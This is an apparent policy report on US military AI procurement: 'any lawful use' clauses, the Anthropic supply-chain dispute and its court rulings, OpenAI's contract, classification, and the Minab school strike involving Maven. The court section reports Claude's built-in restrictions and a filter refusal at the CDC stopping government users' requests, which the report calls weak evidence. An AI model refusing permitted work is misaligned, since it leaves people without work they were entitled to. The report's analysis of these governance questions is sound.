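Officials can waive a test that the government itself requires, but the vendor writes the usage policy, so a government customer that dislikes it normally has to negotiate, accept it or buy from someone else. In January 2026 the Defense Department told its buyers to stop accepting vendors' limits on use. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and two federal courts have issued opposite rulings in the resulting dispute.

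### How a usage policy binds a customer

A customer normally accepts the lab's usage policy to get access to the model. Suppose a political consultant uses a chatbot to write letters to newspapers from invented residents of a town. If the policy forbids this, the lab can warn the consultant or close the account, even if the letters are legal. The lab is the first to interpret its policy, so a consultant whose account is closed has no access to the model while disputing the decision.

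Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The companies that supplied Claude to the department on their own platforms agreed to this policy, so the limits applied to military users partly through other firms' contracts.

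### The "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9 reversed this arrangement. It gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under the clause, the law is the only limit on how the department uses those services. If the vendor and the department disagree about what the law allows, the department can act on its own reading despite the vendor's objections.

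"Lawful" use may also include uses that violate department policy. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute. A unit that skipped the senior review of an autonomous weapon would violate the directive, but the weapon might still comply with the law of war and every act of Congress. The vendor whose model the weapon uses could then have little ground to object under the contract.

Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably cover filters and refusals as well as written terms. That reading makes sense because a model's refusal can block a lawful use just as a contract term can.

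The practical argument for the clause is that one rule for all vendors is much easier to follow than several. A headquarters might use models from five labs, and planners can't be expected to check five policies, each of which a lab might revise, before they ask for help with an operation. But the clause also removes the vendor's limits in the areas where the law sets few.

### The GSA draft clause

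The standard AI clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed in March 2026 contains a similar term. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would go into all GSA solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities.

The contractor would grant the government an irrevocable license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasts, so it could not withdraw the license because it objected to a use. The AI would not be allowed to refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

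The draft GSA clause would override any conflicting policy, term or commercial agreement of the contractor or of a "service provider", the draft's name for a company that supplies the AI without signing the contract. The contractor would be responsible for the service provider's compliance. If a reseller sold an agency access to a model and the lab then suspended the agency for breaking the lab's usage policy, the reseller would probably be in breach, although it has no control over the lab. Resellers would therefore want labs to promise compliance first, which would extend the clause to labs that never deal with GSA directly.

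GSA says the ban on refusals does not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A lab could apparently keep a refusal it trained into the model, but it would have to remove a separate filter that blocks the same request for policy reasons. This is odd, because the user sees a refusal either way. It could also encourage labs to put their limits into the training, where they are harder to adjust for a single customer.

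GSA does not define "discretionary". A filter that blocks child abuse images enforces the law, so it probably would not count as discretionary. A filter that blocks help with dangerous viruses is harder to classify. The lab chose to build it, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A lab could argue that a filter is no longer discretionary once the lab's published framework promises it.

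Several other terms in the draft would help an agency that cares about safety:

- The agency could run its own benchmarks on the deployed model at any time.
- The contractor would have to report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails.
- The contractor would have to provide a way for the agency to oversee the AI, intervene and trace the steps behind an answer.

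GSA would also let the vendor's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. This is good for privacy, but a lab that cannot read an agency's requests will struggle to notice misuse.

Under the draft, an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the license terms for a particular order. Veterans Affairs could promise, for instance, not to use a model to deny treatment without a doctor's review, but an agency in a hurry will probably take the standard terms.

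GSA proposed the clause but then delayed its rollout, and it is unclear whether the clause has since taken effect. If it does, it will bring the military term into civilian procurement, though with a milder result. For example, if a lab forbids customers to predict whether a named person will commit a crime, the GSA clause would let a federal police agency use the model for that anyway. But M-25-21 presumes that crime forecasting is high-impact, so the agency would still have to follow the minimum practices. An intelligence agency doing the same would currently have no public equivalent of those practices to follow.

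### Anthropic's two limits

In fall 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two that had applied from the start, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

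Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the department. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An analyst using location records and public posts might follow twenty people, but a model could follow a million, even if the government had obtained every record legally.

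Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. Claude's legal errors in WARBENCH give this some support, though WARBENCH tested planning rather than a weapon. Unlike the objection to surveillance, this one weakens as models improve.

The department rejected the limits mainly on the grounds that a vendor should not have a veto over military operations. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

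Michael made a more practical complaint in a written declaration, testifying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, it was a bad arrangement, because the department would not have time to call during a missile attack. The two sides could have dealt with this by listing the exceptions in advance, starting with the supervised defensive weapons that Directive 3000.09 already exempts from senior review.

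He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei had told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use.

### From ultimatum to designation

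At the end of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

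Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

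Within hours, civilian agencies began ending their use of Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and the housing finance regulator. None of these three had been part of the argument over weapons.

Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 under two laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let the department exclude risky suppliers of information technology. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He argued that Anthropic's terms restricted the department more than the law did, that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

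### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, citing the risk of managing the department's AI supply during an active war.

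The final rulings followed the same pattern. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27, and a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25.

| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulating or denying a system's function, whatever the motive |
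| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterward were enough |
| Result | Against the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Claude stays out of the department's supply chain |

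Lin found that the 2010 law is aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code in a component, and that a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary, however stubborn it is. She also found that the department had broken its own procedure. It never explained why less drastic measures would not work, although the law requires that explanation. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

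The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not order the department to use Claude. It made clear that the department can choose another vendor and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, began with Claude's behavior. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

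The concern is reasonable, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The refusal that the government cited repeatedly in Lin's court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that there was no evidence the agency was unhappy with the result. A filter made for the public blocking a virologist's question does little to show how a model built for national security users would behave in combat.

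The majority's reading of the 2018 law matters more for other companies. The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

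### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government reported. In her dissent, she argued that Congress aimed the 2018 law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce terms the department finds unreasonable is certain to manipulate, rather than merely at risk of doing so.

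This worries vendors because even an ordinary license limit can fit the majority's definitions quite well. If a mapping company sells an agency a license for 500 users and blocks the 501st, it has controlled how its product operates and declined to allow access. Before excluding the company, the department must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority gave the department a lot of deference on national security, so these conditions may not stop a secretary who is determined to exclude a vendor.

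Both readings have support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law but "an adversary" in a similar 2010 law, which suggests that it meant to cover more people in 2018. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and a general word at the end of a list usually takes some of its meaning from the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better, because Congress is unlikely to have hidden a power over ordinary license terms in a law about supply-chain security.

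### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different laws. Congress barred courts other than the D.C. Circuit from reviewing actions under the 2018 law, so Lin could not have struck down that designation. The D.C. Circuit has no authority over a court in California, whose decisions go to the Ninth Circuit on appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

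In practice, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still protects a firm that, for example, sells boots to the Army and uses Claude for unrelated work, and civilian agencies cannot simply rely on Trump's ban.

The two courts disagreed on free speech, however, though they considered somewhat different speech from the same events. Katsas asked whether the department had acted because Anthropic supports more regulation of AI, and found that it had not. Lin asked whether the department had punished the company for publicly criticizing it during the negotiations. Her conclusion fits the evidence better, because Michael's own memo lists Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The department can fairly answer that it would have wanted to replace any vendor that refused the clause, but that only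 explains why it would stop buying Claude, not why it gave the order to boot makers.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the department's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by November 20.

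Contractors have to plan without knowing how the dispute will end. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Removing Claude from everything goes further than the ruling requires, but a small company may find it cheaper than proving which employees used Claude for which contract.

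### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the department a few hours after Hegseth announced the designation. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted it was "rushed". OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and said the contract limits surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company published only some of the contract's wording, and Tillipman has analyzed what was public in March.

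OpenAI's limits refer to existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The limit on weapons is weaker than it sounds, because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and the contract allows any that comply with it. Anthropic wanted to rule out such weapons altogether until models improve.

OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today". The White House has since ordered a new version of the directive, but OpenAI could hold the department to the 2023 text if this wording keeps that version binding under the contract. The department would still be the first to interpret the text, and outsiders can't tell how the wording is supposed to work without the full contract.

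The limit on surveillance changed within days, after a public backlash. Altman announced on March 2 that the contract would say the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A preamble to this wording, "consistent with applicable laws", names the Fourth Amendment and two national security statutes. Tillipman suspects that the preamble ties the ban to the government's own reading of those laws, so the ban may add little to them.

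The word "intentionally" is the other weak point. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign smuggling ring from a large collection of messages, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans who had written to its members. The ban may not apply, because the analyst did not set out to watch Americans. Tillipman warns that the qualifier could nullify the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or has a procedure for handling such incidental results.

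Some qualifier of this kind is probably unavoidable, because foreign intelligence work picks up some information about Americans, and the department would breach a ban that didn't mention intent by accident. A better term would keep the qualifier and add a duty, such as logging the 300 profiles and deleting them unless a named official approves their use.

According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most useful of the limits because it depends on who is using the model, which is much easier to check than an analyst's intent.

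OpenAI relies most on its technical controls, which it says let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI has more practical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, even though OpenAI accepted "any lawful use." The model also runs only in the cloud, so it cannot easily operate on a drone that loses its connection. That limit may do more to keep it out of autonomous weapons than the policy wording.

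These controls depend on the department's willingness to tolerate them. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". "Safety stack" is the company's name for its filters and monitoring. NSPM-11's rules on approving updates and ending contracts have since weakened the company's position.

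### Whether contracts can govern military AI

Tillipman calls the present approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it is inadequate. A contract binds only those who sign it, and voters may never see its terms, whereas a statute applies to everyone and Congress debates it in public. The government is also the first to interpret a term like "lawful", and disputes take too long to stop a contested use. The administration is meanwhile cutting back the standard procurement rules, so more depends on what each vendor can negotiate.

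OpenAI changed the wording of its surveillance term over a weekend under pressure from angry customers and employees, and Altman announced the change on social media. The new wording was probably an improvement, but a limit that can change so quickly under public pressure could change back if the public mood shifts, possibly without an announcement.

The opposing view is that elected governments, not vendors, should set the limits on military force. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying an essential system while keeping control over its lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Katsas makes a similar point about the Constitution,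 saying that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

There is a good case for letting elected governments, rather than AI companies, set the limits on military use. Amodei and Altman are not elected, and a lab's limits can be arbitrary, as the uneven refusals in WARBENCH suggest. A democracy's choice of which allies to help should not depend on how a company trains its models.

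Tillipman would agree with most of it, since she wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions rather than vendors. The disagreement is about which part of the elected government should decide. An "any lawful use" clause lets the executive decide whatever Congress has not addressed, and the executive is also the customer that wants to use the model. If Amodei is right that surveillance law was not written for AI, that leaves a great deal to the executive. Congress can also act. The Senate committee's 2027 defense bill, for example, would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, whichever company made the model.

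Tillipman's position is weak on timing, because Congress may need years to pass a law on AI surveillance, while labs release new models every few months. Contracts will have to cover some of the gap, and they work well for giving testers access to a model, requiring logs and setting deadlines for reporting faults. A dispute over a late fault report ends in money or a corrected report. Contract law can deliver roughly those remedies, but it cannot undo the surveillance of a million people.

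Anthropic's two limits also call for different treatment. The limit on autonomous weapons resembles the load limit on a crane. The manufacturer knows where the product fails, and a builder who wants to lift more should have to prove that it is safe. The department could respect this limit without giving anyone a veto by presuming that a lab's warning is correct and requiring the department's own testers to rebut it before a senior official can override it. The limit on surveillance is a judgment about what a government should be able to do to its citizens. Labs have no special knowledge of that, so Congress should decide it.

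The supply-chain designation was unnecessary. If elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, they can turn down a vendor whose terms they dislike, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another one. Excluding Anthropic from contractors' defense work as well puts pressure on every other vendor considering asking for a limit. It also strengthens Tillipman's argument, because a contract can hardly restrain a customer that can punish the other side for negotiating. A win for Anthropic at the full D.C. Circuit would restore some of vendors' bargaining power, though each lab would still negotiate its own limits, mostly in private.

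## Classification and outside scrutiny

The public knows a fair amount about Anthropic's two limits because the company sued and the courts published much of the evidence. Agreements that never reach a court are harder to examine. On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allow all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text and asked whether all eight had agreed to the same wording.

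### What each side discloses

| What an outsider might ask | Civilian systems | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI is in use? | Agencies publish inventories | No public inventory |
| Who skipped a requirement? | Agencies publish summaries of waivers | The defense committees get notice of waivers for autonomous weapons |
| Did officials approve it? | Inventories show which practices are complete for high-impact uses | The department does not discuss reviews of particular weapons |
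| What does the contract allow? | Standard terms are public; other records are available on request, with redactions | Mostly secret, apart from excerpts, leaks and court records |
| How well does it work? | Labs publish system cards, and anyone can test a model that is on sale | Cleared staff test it and usually keep the results secret |
| What are the rules? | Public | Mostly public, with a classified annex to NSPM-11 |

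The civilian inventories are useful despite their gaps, because outsiders can compare successive versions, as reporters did with Homeland Security's. Nobody outside the government can make that kind of comparison for a targeting program.

Anyone can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information, which together cover much of a defense AI contract. The oversight section of OpenAI's agreement, for example, is blacked out. Sometimes even the product is secret. In August 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told the department to provide nearly $244 million for undisclosed Palantir products, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026).

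The department has become less open about its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. In 2019 a spokesperson told reporters that no weapon had needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that after the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, officials repeatedly refused to comment on the review of "any particular weapon system" and did not explain why. Declining to discuss a particular weapon is reasonable, since commenting could confirm that the weapon exists. Disclosing only the number of reviews would reveal much less, and the department did so in 2019, when the number was zero.

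The White House announced in NSPM-11 that a classified annex would follow within 90 days. The annex's contents are not public (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*). President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, also had a classified annex, but the list of prohibited uses that accompanied it was public. If the new annex contains such a list, outsiders cannot tell when an agency violates it.

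The policy on national security systems that was due in September could narrow the difference, because the White House asked for it to include reporting requirements. For instance, it could require agencies to publish how many high-impact uses they have on classified networks without naming the uses.

### What stops an outside check

An evaluator examining a classified system needs a security clearance and must convince the government that the work requires access to that particular material. A university group might find a clearance even harder to get than Anthropic did, because many of its researchers may be foreign citizens. The department also decides which outsiders to sponsor, so it can largely choose who scrutinizes its systems.

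Keeping test data secret from the vendor makes the test better, but if no one else can see the data either, outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge whether it covered the right cases. For a targeting tool, they would want to know whether the test images included buildings that were once military and no longer are.

Even an evaluator who gets access may be unable to publish. If the results are classified, the evaluator can report a serious fault only to people with the right clearance. Commercial secrecy makes this worse. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts whether the Pentagon itself always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems.

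The vendor knows the model best, but it usually cannot see how people use it on a closed network, as was the case with Claude Gov. After reports that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Defense Department.

### How Maven works

The Maven Smart System is the department's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, the program that Google left in 2018, and Palantir now supplies most of the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system shows drone video, satellite images, radar and other sources on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models put yellow boxes around possible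 targets. On the same screen, the user picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result.

A language model lets the user ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Claude has done most of this work. Another disclosure came through a lawsuit, when a government brief showed that the military had also used xAI's Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

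In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which began on February 28, 2026, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS puts that at ten times what was possible before. Senior officials said the program identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

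None of these figures shows how often a recommended target was wrong. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to check whether a target is a legitimate military one. Maven only recommends targets, so it probably doesn't need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### The strike on the school in Minab

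On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

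The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated them by 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis reported by the Air Force Times. The school also had its own website.

Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found that the United States was responsible and that old targeting data might be the cause, according to press reports that sources confirmed to the Washington Post (2026). Later reports differ on how the old data remained. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though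 the targeting software displayed these warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly right, but they call for different remedies. If the problem was two unconnected databases, engineers can connect them. If commanders overrode warnings on the screen, better software would not have helped much, and the department should ask who decided that speed mattered more.

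AI's role is also disputed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators listed outdated intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. Outlook India reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

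These claims conflict less than they seem to. If a military database listed the school as part of the base, Maven could have recommended the school as a target while working as designed. Palantir could then fairly deny a software fault, and investigators could still be right to blame the way officers relied on the tool. A test of how accurately Maven labels vehicles would not have revealed this problem, but a test that used out-of-date records and measured whether users noticed might have.

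### What the Pentagon has released

In March Hegseth promised a "thorough probe". In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. O'Connor reports that the department had not released the probe's findings by November 26.

Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Minab school report would be withheld until at least after the midterm elections on November 3, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. By then the report had been almost finished for months. If this is right, classification does not explain the delay, because officials can black out a satellite's capabilities at any time and an election does not change how sensitive they are.

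### Why Anthropic could not say what Claude did

Speaking to Bloomberg in June about Claude's part in the strike, Dario Amodei said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." This is consistent with what Anthropic told the courts. Claude reached Maven through Palantir and ran on classified networks, so the records of what officers asked it belong to the government.

Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web points out that a company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether anyone followed that principle. Amodei may well be right that a human made the decision, since Maven is designed so that a person orders each strike, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes the same about Minab. But neither has said that he saw the records. Anthropic risked a large part of its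 government business over a limit on autonomous weapons, and it has no way to check whether that limit is followed.

### Who can still look inside

The department's inspector general has a legal right of access to any staff and records the office considers necessary. On February 10, 18 days before the war, the office issued a classified evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. The public knows its title and date from the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a June memo in which the office announced a check on open recommendations from this and four other reports. The office has therefore examined part of Maven with full access, but outsiders cannot learn whether it found anything relevant to Minab.

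The inspector general's findings can also become public. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the office found in May that the department's work to protect civilians was largely "inactive" and that, after Hegseth's cuts, the United States could not adequately protect civilians in war zones or track harm to them. The Pentagon's center for preventing civilian casualties shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Officials told The Intercept that the center may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Its annual report to Congress, dated April 4, was still not online in July.

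The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has staff with security clearances and publishes most of its work. In April 2025 it reported on the Defense Department's plan to link sensors and commanders across the services, which now relies heavily on Maven. GAO found that the department had no framework to guide the plan, did not track progress toward concrete goals, and had limited awareness of lessons from its own experiments. These findings are useful and reveal very little to an enemy, but they concern how the department manages the program and do not show whether the AI identifies targets correctly.

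Members of Congress have mostly written letters about Minab. In March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats asked for answers, and the House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Lawmakers again demanded the Pentagon's findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On July 24, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that an analyst had questioned the intelligence as early as 2019, and asked why the school had stayed on the target list and who still had to approve the report.

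Limiting an official's funds applies more pressure than sending a letter, which no one has to answer, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has tried it. Its 2027 defense bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation and two investigations into civilian harm in Yemen, according to Amnesty International USA. The bill was not yet law in early December.

Congress also requires a yearly report on autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments*, the report must list every weapon that senior officials have approved, rejected or are still reviewing, and every weapon that received a waiver, with dates for approvals and waivers. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The first was due at the end of 2025, and the requirement ends in 2029. None seems to have become public,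 and it is unclear whether the department has delivered one. The report would not cover Maven, because it lists only weapons that fall under the senior review.

Government institutes test some frontier models in secret before release, under the June executive order on cyber capabilities. The public has seen little of the results. For example, it learned of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an interest in a favorable one. Tests of hacking ability also would not show how well a model helps an officer choose targets.

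### The case for secrecy

Publishing test results for a military model can help an enemy evade it. If a defense department disclosed that a model misses trucks under netting at dusk, an enemy would move its trucks that way. Even a vague statement that the model had failed its trials would help an enemy decide when it was safe to move. Civilian agencies seldom have this problem. A tenant who learns that a benefits model makes mistakes can appeal, and the disclosure does not make the model more dangerous.

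Small disclosures can also reveal sensitive information when combined. If one document gives the height at which a drone flies, another the resolution of its camera, and a third the date of its last software update, an engineer could use all three to estimate what the drone can recognize. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Center for a New American Security, describes this "aggregate" risk in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

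But the department itself admits it classifies badly. In an October 2026 memo, Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures cause "dysfunction", delay the release of critical information and erode public trust. An earlier notice about the Air Force's classification software mentioned frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Wallin thinks most of the information is not very sensitive.

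Feinberg's remedy is to use AI to help classify documents, starting with a small trial within six months. This could reduce the backlog, but a model that marks too much as secret would overclassify documents faster than a clerk could. Somebody should measure how often the model classifies documents too strictly or too loosely, and those error rates could be published because they would reveal almost nothing to an enemy.

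There is a strong argument for keeping secret the conditions in which a system fails, but only a weak one for keeping the procedures around it secret. Kaine asked how an analyst can report a doubt about a target and what happens after that, and the department could answer both questions without describing any sensors.

### Cleared evaluators and public summaries

One proposal is to give security clearances to evaluators who work for neither the department nor the vendor. For a system like Maven, they would need test data, records of what the software recommended and later findings about what each missile hit. They could then check whether recommendations based on old images were wrong more often. Anthropic cannot check this, and Palantir has little incentive to publish the results.

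Outside evaluators of classified systems would be hard to recruit, because few people have both a high clearance and recent experience with frontier models. They would also depend on the Defense Department for access, and a program office that disliked their findings could stop inviting them. It would be better for them to serve fixed terms and report to GAO or the inspector general. Even then, they would mainly inform officials and a few members of Congress.

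With an unclassified summary, everyone else could learn who tested the system, whether typical users took part, how many serious faults remained open, and whether anyone had waived a test. Congress already asks for something similar in the yearly report on autonomous weapons. Extending that report to software that recommends targets would probably be the most useful single change, because the report would then cover Maven.

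The agency being judged writes the summaries, so it could report that a tool "met requirements" without disclosing that it had lowered those requirements. The cleared evaluators could guard against this by signing a statement that the summary is fair, or refusing to, so the two proposals would work much better together than separately.

Neither would help if the department did not collect the facts. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The department had also abandoned a database meant to track such harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries rarely ask vendors for features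 that prevent civilian harm.

Buyers could use the contract to ask for a targeting tool that shows the age of the newest image behind each recommendation, keeps analysts' objections visible, and logs who approved each strike. Someone would then have to compare the logs with the damage, but according to Cooper, Central Command's civilian harm team has shrunk from ten people to one.

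## Britain, the European Union and NATO

US allies also treat military and civilian AI separately, but they divide the rules differently. The European Union separates the two by statute and leaves nearly all military rules to its member states. Britain's armed forces have a single directive for most of their AI, and parts of it are stricter than the guidance for civilian departments. NATO cannot legislate for its members, so it relies on agreed principles and on the contracts it signs, including one for a version of Maven.

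### What the AI Act leaves out

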